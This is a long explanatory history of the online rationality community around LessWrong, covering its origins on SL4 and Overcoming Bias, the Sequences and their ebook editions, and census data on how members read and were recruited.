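# How online rationality communities concerned with AI risk grew, and why they stayed small

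## What are these communities, and how did they form?

The rationality community is a loose network of people who want to reason better. It is centered on a few blogs and forums, and its members meet both online and in person. Members call themselves rationalists, and many live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their main gathering place is LessWrong, a community blog and forum that opened in February 2009. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted people to think clearly enough to take the danger from advanced AI seriously. Many members also read Scott Alexander, who wrote for LessWrong before starting his own blogs, Slate Star Codex in 2013 and Astral Codex Ten in 2021. The community has stayed small, but its ideas have reached AI companies, wealthy donors and the press.

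The name "rationalist" can mislead, because in philosophy it means someone who trusts reason over observation, whereas the LessWrong kind put great weight on experiments and statistics. Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, published on 16 March 2009, defines two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is the systematic pursuit of true beliefs, which he compared to drawing a map that matches the territory. Instrumental rationality is the systematic pursuit of one's goals, whatever they are, which he sometimes called "winning". Probability theory formalizes the first by setting out how strongly to believe a claim given the evidence, and decision theory formalizes the second by setting out which action to choose given one's beliefs and preferences. Yudkowsky thought these theories left out much of what makes rationality hard for people, and most of the community's writing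 is about those difficulties.

AI risk, the community's other main subject, is the danger that advanced AI systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The idea is older than the community. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good suggested that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become far more intelligent than people, which he called an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized a related idea in 1983, the singularity, a point after which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict.

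In 2011, Yudkowsky began his version of the argument with hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, far below what physics allows, so a mind a million times faster than a human one ought to be possible. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He then argued that human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and that very few of the others would be good to build. He also argued that a machine that can rewrite itself will tend to keep its original goals. His analogy was that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because by his present values the result would be terrible. If the same holds for machines, the first self-improving AI needs the right goals from the start. Yudkowsky called a machine with those goals "Friendly AI". He conceded that the Gandhi argument was informal. The standard mathematics of rational choice breaks down when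 an agent reasons about changing the part of itself that makes the changes, and he was still working on a fix.

Outsiders often confuse the rationality community with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. The two groups share people, habits of thought and a concern with AI. But the name "effective altruism" dates only from 2011, and the movement drew on philosophers such as Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill as well as on LessWrong. Effective altruists also spend much of their effort on global health and farm animals. A person can be a rationalist without giving to charity, or an effective altruist without having read Yudkowsky. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents, or 21.7 percent, identified as effective altruists. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists,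 31 percent of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 that share had dropped to 8.2 percent. People volunteer for these surveys, so the figures reflect keen members more than the membership as a whole, but they are consistent with two overlapping groups, with effective altruism soon finding other ways to recruit.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

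Much of what people now say about the early years comes from memory, often after a decade or two. The archived emails and web pages are less detailed but more reliable for dates.

Accounts of these communities usually begin with the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s, where transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome current human limits, argued about the far future. One participant, writing more than twenty years later, could not remember how they had found the list, but their best guess was a link on the technology site Slashdot. They were fairly sure that nanobots or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) had something to do with it.

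On that list, the young Yudkowsky wrote about "shock levels". He argued that most people cannot think coherently about a future technology too many levels beyond what they already know. He then started a separate list, SL4, named after the fourth and most shocking level, to discuss superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which draws on the list's own archive, dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. A later history on LessWrong gives "around 2001", which is a year late.

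The shock levels matter for the question of size because, according to the SL4 founder's own theory, most newcomers would be unable to follow the conversation. The mailing list was for people who already accepted the strangest premises, and nobody on it was trying to guide the general public up from the first level. That work began only later, with the blogs.

Yudkowsky, born on 11 September 1979 according to an EA Forum entry, was twenty when he opened the list. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes him as a stubbornly original theorist who never attended college and wrote with the arrogance of the self-taught, which the interviewer considered part of his charm. He had published the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, at seventeen. In July 2000, five months after the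 first SL4 email, he and others incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

Yudkowsky was not worried about AI at first. According to the summary of his own account in *The final book of rationality* (2018), as a teenager he thought intelligence was essential to ethics and wisdom, so he expected a superintelligence to be supremely moral and meant to spend his life bringing the singularity about. When his parents told him that he needed life experience, he disagreed. He stopped believing that intelligence brings morality sometime between 2000 and 2003, so the institute was founded just before he changed his mind or as he began to. The former Extropian remembers Yudkowsky as set on Friendly AI from about the beginning of SL4, where he argued that advanced AI would be dangerous by default.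 Both accounts can be true, since the list ran for several years, but the former Extropian's leaves out the order of events and the fact that the best-known advocate of caution about AI began as an enthusiast for building it quickly.

### Why an AI theorist took up teaching

A history page on LessWrong, written years later, describes SL4's founder as frequently annoyed and disappointed that others on the list and its chat channel could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. His attempts to teach them Bayes' theorem failed.

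Bayes' theorem is a rule for how much to change one's mind in light of new evidence. It is written P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H|E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given the evidence E, P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, P(H) is the probability of H before seeing the evidence, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. If a disease affects 10 people in 1,000, and a test flags 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy, it will flag 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones. A person who tests positive therefore has 9 chances in 108, or about 8 percent, of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is. Arguments about whether AI will be dangerous call for the same kind of weighing, but there are no test results to count.

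The former Extropian remembers being one of the failed pupils. They say that in one exchange they could not manage a simple piece of Bayesian reasoning, which exasperated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote an introduction to Bayes' theorem. They add that they and their friends were already convinced that AI was going to be dangerous, but did not know how to think well enough to help.

Yudkowsky then mostly stopped posting to the list and worked on AI safety directly. According to the LessWrong history page, he could not make as much progress alone as he wanted, so he decided to teach the reasoning skills that the research required. He intended to create a lasting culture whose members would find and train new AI safety researchers without him, so that he could go back to his own work.

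That plan may look neater in hindsight than it was at the time. *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, an essay from LessWrong's first spring, contains an earlier account by Yudkowsky. He wrote that his institute had bogged down for years until he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". ("Recursed" is a programmer's word, meaning here that he had stepped back to solve a smaller problem on which the first one depended.) So he was already linking the institute's trouble to the turn to teaching. Researchers are less prominent in the essay, where he was thinking mostly about supporters, and even "supportive bystanders", of causes that take more than the usual amount of rationality to appreciate.

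His 2011 explanation was closer to the essay than to the history page. He said he had tried for years, with little success, to get other people involved, and had concluded that he must go back and explain the basics first. He argued that an appeal to save the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience had heard of scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a large harm as about a small one. He also claimed that his institute had grown faster, and attracted more interesting people, since he began explaining those basics. He offered no figures and was not a neutral judge, but the remark shows that he thought the essays had to bring in donors and colleagues as well as train researchers.

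Yudkowsky made this connection on stage at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, according to an outside report in The New Atlantis (2009). He went through the errors that distort people's judgement of extinction. Nobody remembers an extinction, so none comes to mind, and future technology is hard to picture. People also follow what others do, so like bystanders at an accident, they do nothing when nobody else acts. He included the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of finding a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although each added detail can only lower the odds. He finished by asking why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence. The talk assumes that poor reasoning keeps people from worrying about AI. The whole enterprise rests on that assumption, so it has no obvious place for someone who reasons well and still finds the argument about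 AI weak.

### Overcoming Bias

Yudkowsky found his first large audience on Overcoming Bias, a blog started in November 2006 by Robin Hanson, an economist who favours cynical explanations of human behaviour. The first post appears to date from the 20th. According to Rice's timeline, an early snapshot of the site listed 21 contributors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Justin Wolfers and Hal Finney, whom the former Extropian also remembers from the mailing list. But Hanson and Yudkowsky did most of the writing. Over the next two years Yudkowsky posted essays on reasoning almost daily, and these became the core of what readers now call the Sequences.

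He wrote there alongside people with broader interests than those on SL4. The archived front page of Overcoming Bias (2009) for 6 March 2009 has posts on why a frozen pizza lists its sugar as "evaporated cane juice", on the thin evidence behind guidelines for heart care, on the new Obama administration's economic plans, and on status as the hidden motive for much of what donors and investors do. Readers could enjoy these posts without having an opinion about superintelligence. The page also has an invitation to a readers' meetup a week later at a contributor's home in Springfield, Virginia, so readers were already meeting in person before LessWrong was a month old.

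In late 2008, AI became the main subject of the community's founding blog. In a long series of posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very fast, an event they called "foom", a word from comic books. James Miller and Carl Shulman wrote guest posts. Hanson did not accept Yudkowsky's view that a single system would race ahead of everyone else. The blog's two main writers thus disagreed on the point that made AI look most urgent to Yudkowsky, and the community that grew out of the blog had no agreed doctrine on it to offer its first readers.

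### LessWrong opens

Two writers dominated the blog Overcoming Bias, which made it poorly suited to a community, and by the winter of 2008 its owners were discussing what to do with it. Someone registered the domain lesswrong.com on 10 December. On 27 January 2009 Yudkowsky announced plans for a new, more open sister site, built from the source code of Reddit, where users post links and vote on them. Readers would be able to publish full essays, everyone would vote posts and comments up or down, and replies would appear beneath the comments they answered. The chief editors would then promote the best posts to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the front page for both sites. Yudkowsky pointed out that a reader had written the most popular post in the blog's history.

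The readers who replied were divided. One asked how he meant to avoid "the downward drag of democracy". Another doubted that the format would change much, since hardly anyone besides Hanson and Yudkowsky was submitting posts, and a person with the time to write good ones regularly might as well start a blog. Several cited Hacker News, a programmers' forum with a similar voting system, as proof that such a site could stay civil. One of its admirers suggested that if users write long posts on obscure subjects and ignore the trolls, ordinary visitors will get bored and leave. Another commenter thought Hacker News had stayed good because it was obscure, having gathered from the voting sites Digg and Reddit that such a place does not deteriorate as long as it remains sufficiently unpopular. These were passing comments, some of them jokes, and nobody adopted them as policy, but they show that some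 of the blog's readers saw a large audience as a danger even before the new site had one.

Sources disagree about LessWrong's launch date because the site opened in stages. A test version went live on 26 February 2009. Readers could register and comment, but only administrators could post, according to Yudkowsky's notice that day, which Rice's timeline reproduces. He wanted to see whether the software was stable and how threading and voting would affect the tone of the comments. General posting began on 5 March. LessWrong's history page gives February, the month of the test launch, as the founding date, while an EA Forum entry gives early March, when general posting began.

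The first visitors to LessWrong found invitations to talk. According to the notice of 26 February, no old posts had yet been imported. An archived list of posts on LessWrong (2009) shows that Yudkowsky asked readers for their "rationalist origin story" on 25 February, opened a thread for bugs and feature requests the next day, and asked on the 27th for the most important thing they had learned. The origin story thread eventually drew 414 comments and the bug thread 674. Yudkowsky's old essays followed, arranged in series for reading in order, and they gave a site with few authors a large body of work that newcomers could be told to read. Later accounts also describe the site as having grown from these essays, which is true of its first year apart from the very start. Some of the early users came from SL4.

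Anyone could publish a post once they had 20 points of karma, a running score that rose with each upvote on their comments. Administrators could make exceptions, but Yudkowsky expected to make few. Newcomers therefore had to start by writing comments that existing users liked. They could perhaps earn enough karma in one good afternoon, and this was much easier than getting past the editors at Overcoming Bias. Still, the first few hundred users, mostly readers of a blog about bias and a mailing list about superintelligence, decided by their votes who could write posts next.

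The new site had several writers from the start. Hanson wrote two of the first posts there that Overcoming Bias recommended to its readers. One asked how people could test their own rationality, given how easily everyone finds reasons to think themselves more rational than others. The other, "The Costs of Rationality", warned that a sincere effort to hold true beliefs can interfere with many parts of ordinary life, and asked readers whether they were willing to accept that. Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon contributed a post that compared careful habits of thought to washing one's hands. The plan to make Overcoming Bias the front page was dropped. By 6 March the two sites were linking to each other's latest posts in their sidebars, and Overcoming Bias eventually became Hanson's personal blog.

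### Two months without AI

When Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, he banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human mind) until the end of April 2009. A visitor in the first weeks would therefore have found almost nothing about the subject that had driven him to write. LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records that users joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and occasionally "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

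The ban began on the old blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky declared a two-month halt to singularity posts on 9 February. He said they had crowded out rationality in the previous months, during his debate with Hanson. LessWrong's "About" page then extended the ban to the new site to keep it on topic while it was getting established. The ban there lasted nine weeks, counting from the opening of the test version.

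LessWrong readers took the ban on discussing AI seriously. When one listed several unorthodox opinions about AI in a thread on unusual beliefs, another replied that such topics had to wait until May and that the discussion should stop. A third asked whether the ban covered Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly. People also discussed creating a separate site for AI. Commenters there would have to know the rationality material first, while nobody on LessWrong would need to know anything about AI.

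Yudkowsky was open about his interest in AI around the time of the ban, and the record does not support reading it as a way to hide the site's real purpose until the audience had settled in. The old blog had just run weeks of argument about AI under his own name, and the "About" page gave the rule and its end date. In his essay on common causes, from the same weeks, he called the site's usefulness to outside causes a "not-so-hidden agenda" and gave his own institute as the extreme case. He had also put AI in second place in his post of 7 February, two days before he announced the halt. MinibearRex (2013), in *The Thing That I Protect*, summarises that post as saying that he was driven by the hope of a future much better than the present, with Friendly AI as a means to it. The ban does show that he thought a community about reasoning needed time to form before AI could safely return as a topic.

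### Raising the waterline

With AI excluded as a topic, Yudkowsky wrote about what a community of rationalists might be for. LessWrong groups these essays as "The Craft and the Community", the last series in his two years of near-daily posts, and describes them as a list of action items and warnings for anyone who might later try to build such a community.

The best known of them, *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, appeared on 12 March 2009, a week after posting opened. Yudkowsky, an atheist writing at the height of the "new atheist" books, compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, whose removal would do nothing about the gas. If every religious belief vanished overnight, the habits of mind that had let people hold them would remain and keep producing other errors. He asked what one could teach people, without mentioning religion, that would raise their general standard of thinking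 so far that religion could not survive. This would require a great many ordinary people to learn to think a little better, whereas a programme to train AI safety researchers needs perhaps a few dozen very able people.

In his essay on common causes, Yudkowsky argued that atheists, campaigners for legal marijuana and his own institute all gained when people reasoned better, so they could share teaching material. He wrote that it was fine that many of the rationalists he created would take no interest in AI, since nobody can capture all the value they create. In return, each group would have to stop insisting, in general company, that its own cause was the best in the world.

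Yudkowsky argued that causes do not compete for a fixed sum of donations, because donors keep separate mental accounts for separate purposes, and hearing about a second cause may increase the total they are willing to give. He also passed on a remark by the incoming president of an organisation he did not name. Its message, "this is the best thing you can do", had not worked well, while the X Prize Foundation did very well by telling rich people "here is a cool thing you can do". Yudkowsky agreed that the grander claim adds hardly any motivation and invites comparison with every other good cause. He saw a risk that some groups would take recruits from the common pool and send none back, but thought the shared material could simply stop mentioning those groups.

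He did not estimate how many rationalists all this might produce, and the only number in the essay is small. He wrote that projects like his had few supporters, who were scattered and a little lonely, and that if they all thought of themselves as parts of one movement, there would be a much better chance of "finding ten of us in any given city".

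## How did the founding essays circulate, and how were they collected?

Most of the near-daily posts that became the Sequences take a few minutes to read and make a single point. But Yudkowsky often built on earlier points and linked to the posts where he had made them, so a newcomer who followed every link could spend an evening reading and still not reach the first posts.

A "sequence" was a group of posts on one theme. Yudkowsky started with what it means to believe something, what counts as evidence, and how people defend beliefs they want to keep. He went on to natural selection, the ways words mislead, quantum mechanics and the basis of morality. AI comes up throughout, often as a test of understanding, since anyone who claims to know how the mind does something should have an idea how to build a machine that does the same. Comparatively few posts argue directly that AI is dangerous.

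### From a falling tree to AI

One run of posts from the summer of 2007 starts with an old puzzle and ends with AI research. In late July, Yudkowsky published "Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)", about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, meaning that the air vibrates, and another says no, meaning that nobody hears anything. Both would expect to hear the same thing on a sound recorder left by the tree, even though they seem to disagree. Yudkowsky advised asking what each belief leads one to expect, and giving up beliefs that lead one to expect nothing.

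About three weeks later, in "Fake Explanations", he applied this idea to a physics class. Before her students come in, a teacher turns around a metal plate next to a hot radiator, so that the near side is cool and the far side is warm. The students touch the plate and try to explain the difference. Some suggest air currents, others an unusual metal. None of them says that the result seems impossible, although it should surprise them. "Heat conduction" doesn't explain either result if it can account for a cool near side as easily as a hot one.

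Yudkowsky returned to the example of the metal plate two days later in "Guessing the Teacher's Password". He argued that a student who answers "heat conduction" may only be repeating a phrase the teacher has used, in the hope of earning a mark, without making any claim about the metal. In "Fake Causality" he gave a historical case, phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned. They could use it to explain any fire afterwards, but it did not help them predict anything. "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" made the same criticism of the "vital force" that some nineteenth-century scientists believed in. People who accepted that answer stopped asking questions, though they understood life no better than before.

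Yudkowsky admitted that these were easy targets, so in "The Futility of Emergence" he chose a claim that scientists and philosophers still often make, that intelligence "emerges" from the brain's neurons. He suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" in such sentences and checking whether they lost any meaning.

At the end of August, Yudkowsky posted "Say Not 'Complexity'", an anecdote about a young man named Marcello who hoped to work with him on AI. Yudkowsky had asked how an AI might discover for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello began to answer that it would need complexity to do various things, and Yudkowsky told him not to use the word. Someone who had read the previous month's posts would recognize this as the same kind of explanation as phlogiston, and would see why a person who plans to build a mind can't rely on it. Without those posts, the anecdote would seem to be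 about a teacher being strict about vocabulary.

### Finding a way in

Readers who followed the blog in 2007 got these steps in order, a day or two apart. Those who arrived later found an archive of several hundred posts. LessWrong and its wiki had index pages that sorted the posts into series with short summaries, but the series depended on one another and had no agreed starting point. Many regulars recommended reading everything in order of publication, but that did not fully work because Yudkowsky had added references to later posts in some of the earlier ones.

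Some readers made their own ebooks. One person downloaded a file labelled as the Sequences and read it all before discovering that it contained every blog post Yudkowsky had written from 2006 to 2010. They realized this because the file included only Yudkowsky's half of his debate with Hanson.

In 2011, volunteers on LessWrong began to re-read the essays. Each day one of them posted a link to the next essay, with a short summary from the wiki and a new space for comments. People who had missed the original discussions could argue about an essay with others who had just read it. The volunteers followed the order and roughly the pace of the original blog, and in 2013 they reached the posts from LessWrong's first weeks.

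### "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, released an official ebook on 12 March 2015. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, edited it and chose 333 essays from 2006 to 2009. He arranged them in 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, and grouped the sequences into six books. "Map and Territory" is about belief and evidence, and "How to Actually Change Your Mind" is about self-deception. "The Machine in the Ghost" covers evolution, minds and words, while "Mere Reality" covers physics and the methods of science. "Mere Goodness" is about values. The last book, "Becoming Stronger", is about self-improvement and closes with the sequence "The Craft and the Community".

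The ebook, the community's main textbook, mostly keeps Yudkowsky's original wording, but its selection of essays differs considerably from the old sequences. In *Announcement*, his post about the coming ebook, Bensinger said he had added 58 essays from outside the official sequences and removed 105 from within them, so the old sequences must have held about 380 posts. He heavily cut the material on quantum physics and the foundations of morality, and left out most of "Fun Theory", a series about what life would be like in a very good future. He also left out the debate with Hanson, the community's longest argument about AI, because MIRI already offered it as a separate ebook.

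Bensinger wrote an introduction for each of the collection's six books, and Yudkowsky added a short preface. The collection also includes five older essays from Yudkowsky's personal website, and Bensinger set up a glossary of jargon that readers could edit. On a reader's suggestion, Bensinger chose the title *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* to warn people not to expect a self-help manual or an academic text. The zombies in the title are those discussed by philosophers, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness.

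MIRI let people pay whatever they liked for the download, including nothing, and sold the Kindle version on Amazon for $4.99. Bensinger said that MIRI received $3.50 of every $5 spent there. He released the text under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it non-commercially if they credit the original and share the result on the same terms. He timed the release for the week Yudkowsky finished *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), his popular fan fiction, because many of its readers might not hear from Yudkowsky again.

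No sales or download figures for the ebook seem to be public. Bensinger gave only the income per copy, which doesn't show how many people bought or finished the book. Even sales and download figures would leave out some readers, since friends could legally share copies and the old posts remained free on LessWrong.

Bensinger put the book's length at about 1,800 pages. Assuming 300 words a page, it would take about 36 hours to read at 250 words a minute. With 250 to 350 words a page, the range is 30 to 42 hours. The typical respondent to LessWrong's 2011 reader survey spent 15 minutes a day on the site. At that rate, the book would take nearly five months, with no time left to read anything new.

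### The faults in the preface

In his preface, Yudkowsky wrote that he had done many things wrong. He thought his biggest mistake was to treat theory as the hard part of learning to think this way, when practice was harder. He had also chosen grand, abstract problems as examples instead of trying to help people with everyday life, and had written too much about rational belief and too little about rational action. He regretted organizing the posts poorly and said he should have set up a wiki much earlier. He also said he had been too ready to call ideas stupid when they seemed stupid to him.

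As editor, Bensinger corrected some of this by giving the essays a sensible order and softening a few examples, but he could not turn them into a course of exercises without writing a different book. One reader pointed out that the main introduction, right after the preface, opens with someone drawing coloured balls from an urn, the sort of abstract example Yudkowsky had apologized for. Bensinger replied that he had picked it because Yudkowsky uses it again later, and asked for better ideas.

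Other readers disagreed about how far the edit should have gone. A commenter under *Announcement* was disappointed that it had not gone further, because people they showed the essays to often accepted the argument but found the examples terrible and needlessly offensive. Another reader complained after the release that the changes had made the prose feel neutered. These are single comments, but they show how hard it is to revise a text for newcomers when its most devoted readers know the original lines by heart.

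### Print, audio and shorter versions

Some of those readers wanted printed copies. One asked for a leather-bound copy to leave to a daughter. Another promised to spend at least $250 on printed volumes, or $500 if there was a handsome edition, mainly to give them away. Bensinger preferred to see how people used the ebook before starting on print, and he thought a 300-page book would be much easier to sell than an 1,800-page one. MIRI published the first two books as separate paperbacks in December 2018, almost four years after the ebook. An entry on LessWrong still lists print volumes as planned for an unknown date, although at least those two are already out.

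A company called Castify had been recording an audio version for months before the ebook appeared, and Bensinger guessed that the whole set would cost about $50. Because re-recording is expensive, some of the audio keeps Yudkowsky's older wording where the ebook has a revised one.

The full text of the book can be read in a browser at readthesequences.com, in Bensinger's order. Volunteers also translated essays into other languages, including Russian and Portuguese. The organizer of the Portuguese effort asked MIRI for a public list of changes to the ebook so that the translators could keep up. About a third of the people who took the 2012 census did not have English as their first language, but the census could not reach people who would have read the essays only in translation.

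Before the release, someone asked Bensinger for an abridged version of around 300 pages. He answered that cutting that much would require rewriting much of the material, and that writing a new handbook might be better. He hoped that "Map and Territory" could serve as a short introduction in the meantime. The LessWrong team later took the simpler approach of selecting about fifty of the essays, which it called the Highlights. If these are of average length, they take five or six hours to read. By 2023 the Highlights were well enough known to be an answer option in the census question about the Sequences, though only 27 of the 558 respondents that year chose it.

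### How much of it people read

The censuses provide the only real figures on how much of the Sequences people have read. Scott Alexander ran the early ones and published the counts in *2011 Survey Results* and *2012 Survey Results* (2012). The table also includes the 2023 and 2024 censuses, which other organizers ran. Percentages are of everyone who took part that year, including the few who skipped the question.

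| Census | Respondents | Had read all or nearly all | Had read about half or more | Had never looked at them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 253 (23.2%) | 589 (54.0%) | 89 (8.2%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 306 (25.6%) | 673 (56.3%) | 122 (10.2%) |
| 2023 | 558 | 211 (37.8%) | 328 (58.8%) | 51 (9.1%) |
| 2024 | 279 | 111 (39.8%) | 174 (62.4%) | 26 (9.3%) |

Some of Alexander's published percentages do not match his counts. For 2012, he reported that 24.9 percent of respondents had read nearly everything, but his count of 306 people is 25.6 percent of all respondents. For 2011, he reported that the 234 people who had given the Sequences only a quick glance were 32.5 percent of the total, but they were 21.5 percent. The 2011 error matters more because it makes this group look like a third of the respondents instead of a fifth.

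Even some of the original audience had not read all of the essays. In the 2011 census, 302 respondents said they had been around since the Overcoming Bias days, when Yudkowsky was still writing them. Only 253 respondents in total had read nearly all of the essays, so at least 49 of those 302 had not. In 2012, 99 people learned that the Sequences existed from the census itself. In his write-up, Alexander told them that reading the Sequences would help them understand the site's conversations much better.

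The share of census respondents who had read nearly everything was much higher in 2024 than in 2012, but their number had fallen from 306 to 111. The 2024 census had less than a quarter as many respondents, and its organizer admitted putting less effort into publicity. The people who still took part had probably also been around longer, which gave them more time to get through a very long book. The median respondent had spent two years on LessWrong in 2012 and five years in the community in 2024. The higher share therefore doesn't show that LessWrong's readers had become more diligent.

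In every year, the respondents had probably read much more than ordinary visitors. To take part, a person had to see the announcement during the few weeks when the census was open and then answer dozens of personal questions. Regulars were much more likely to do both than people who followed a link to a single essay. In the 2012 figures, about three quarters of those who had written posts for the main section of the site had also taken the 2011 census, compared with about a quarter of those who only read. Some of those who only read were newer, which accounts for part of the gap.

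A commenter who analysed the 2011 data found that people who had read more of the Sequences tended to have more karma and to have been in the community longer. A survey that attracts the most involved people will therefore overstate how much the rest have read. The organizer of the 2024 census saw the same problem in answers about how people used the site. Of the 273 people who answered, 74 had written a post that moderators put on the front page, and the organizer refused to believe that this proportion was true of LessWrong's users in general.

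The survey also missed some committed members. Alexander knew people who had arranged their lives around the community but had never taken the survey, often because they met others at meetups or in a chat channel and seldom looked at the site. Such people are surely far fewer than the passing visitors, so the percentages in the table are best read as describing the core readership.

More recent figures may exist. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open into January 2026, with an analysis planned for later that month. LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, still listed no results for it in June 2026.

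### Collecting what came later

In 2012, Alexander asked people to describe LessWrong in 140 characters. One wrote that it "contains the great Sequences, some of Luke's posts, and very little else", referring to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. The remark was unfair to several good writers, but newcomers had an obvious reading list for Yudkowsky and nothing comparable for most of the others.

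After Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander was the first writer to get a large collection of his own. The Codex gathers his essays for LessWrong readers, much as the ebook gathers Yudkowsky's. In the 2023 census, 138 people (24.7 percent) had read all or nearly all of it, compared with 211 for the Sequences. Another 66 had never heard of it, four times as many as had never heard of the Sequences. Some of those 66 may still have read many of his essays, since he also had a large following on his own blogs.

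The LessWrong team started an annual review for everyone else's writing. The first took place in December 2019 and covered posts from 2018. Users nominated posts that had remained useful to them, other users wrote reviews, some of them critical, and authors could revise their work in response. Established members then voted. The team deliberately waited at least a year before reviewing posts, because readers tend to upvote what they enjoy in the week it appears, and the team wanted to find the posts they still relied on later.

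The vote used a quadratic system. Each voter had a fixed budget of points, and the number of points a vote required rose roughly with the square of its strength, so backing a post twice as strongly took about four times as many. A person who strongly backed a favourite therefore had fewer points left for other posts. This gave voters a reason to show how much they valued each post, instead of giving the maximum to everything they liked. The team has since repeated the review every year and features the fifty or so highest-ranked posts prominently on the site.

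The team turned the results of the first two reviews into printed books. *A Map That Reflects the Territory*, drawn from 2018 posts, came out in December 2020 as a set of five small volumes on epistemology, agency, coordination, curiosity and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). *The Engines of Cognition*, drawn from 2019 posts, followed a year later in four volumes on trust, modularity, incentives and failure. Many authors contributed to each set, and most wrote their essays to stand alone, so readers can start almost anywhere, which they could not do with the Sequences.

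## How did readers find the community and become participants?

Most members first read something else, such as a blog, a programmers' forum or a Harry Potter story, and followed a link to LessWrong. Some stayed to read, fewer opened an account and commented, and fewer still went to a meetup, took a workshop or found a job with one of the community's organisations. Some people skipped steps, since anyone could go to a meetup with a friend without having read the site.

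### Where readers came from

The organizers of several censuses asked respondents how they had found LessWrong. The table compares the answers from 2012, 2013 and 2023. The 2012 column comes from *2012 Survey Results*, where Alexander gave only a percentage for links on other blogs. The 2012 and 2013 percentages include people who skipped the question, but the 2023 percentages do not.

| First contact | 2012 | 2013 | 2023 |
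|---|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 262 (22.1%) | 400 (24.4%) | 149 (28.5%) |
| A link on another blog | 23.5% | 373 (22.8%) | 135 (25.8%) |
| Overcoming Bias | 265 (22.4%) | 285 (17.4%) | 41 (7.8%) |
| A friend | 147 (12.4%) | 241 (14.7%) | 58 (11.1%) |
| A search engine | not given | 148 (9.0%) | 39 (7.5%) |

Excluding people who skipped the question and those who had been around since Overcoming Bias, about 30 percent of respondents in each of the three years found the community through HPMOR, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. HPMOR's share of all respondents rose over the years mostly because the earliest readers, who arrived before the story existed, gradually left.

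The organizer of the 2023 census checked whether HPMOR led only because many people had joined while Yudkowsky was still writing it. Among people who had been in the community for five years or less, it was still the most common answer, given by 65 of 302 (21.5 percent), and Alexander's blogs came second with 56. Among the other respondents, 38 percent had come through HPMOR. The story was therefore still bringing people in long after it ended, but it accounted for a smaller share of newer members than of earlier ones.

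The blog links came from many sites. In 2012, 20 people named Common Sense Atheism, 20 named Hacker News and 15 named Reddit. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Common Sense Atheism, had gone from reading LessWrong to running Yudkowsky's institute by the end of 2011. Four people came from RationalWiki, whose editors were often hostile to LessWrong. The eleven sites Alexander listed, each clearly named by at least three people, together account for only 94 people, about a third of those who had followed a link from a blog.

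By 2023, Scott Alexander had brought in far more readers than any other blogger. His blog Slate Star Codex was less than a year old at the time of the 2013 census, when 20 people named it. In 2023, 85 respondents had come from his two blogs and 50 from all other blogs combined. HPMOR, Alexander's blogs and Overcoming Bias together brought in more than half of the 2023 respondents, so recruitment depended heavily on what three or four people wrote. Only 21 respondents came from effective altruism sites, and five from favourable news coverage.

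Friends brought in between 11 and 15 percent of survey respondents, so most people seem to have found the community on their own by reading. LessWrong therefore had less of the word-of-mouth growth that can keep a group growing when its best-known members stop writing. In a group that grows mainly this way, each new member may bring another.

As with the figures on reading, the census misses anyone who followed a link and left the same afternoon.

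### The Harry Potter story

Yudkowsky posted the first chapters of HPMOR on a fan fiction website in February 2010, under the pen name "Less Wrong". In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at wizard school determined to study magic by experiment. Several early chapters have titles taken from research on human judgement, such as "The Planning Fallacy" and "Positive Bias".

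In "Positive Bias", Harry tells his classmate Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and lets her ask about other sets of three before she says what it is. She asks about sets that match her guess, finds that they fit, and gives an answer that is too narrow. Harry's rule allows any three numbers in ascending order, which she could have discovered only by trying a set she expected to fail. Yudkowsky had described the same experiment, by the psychologist Peter Wason, in an August 2007 essay. His notes to readers pointed them to LessWrong, where someone who liked the scene could find the essay.

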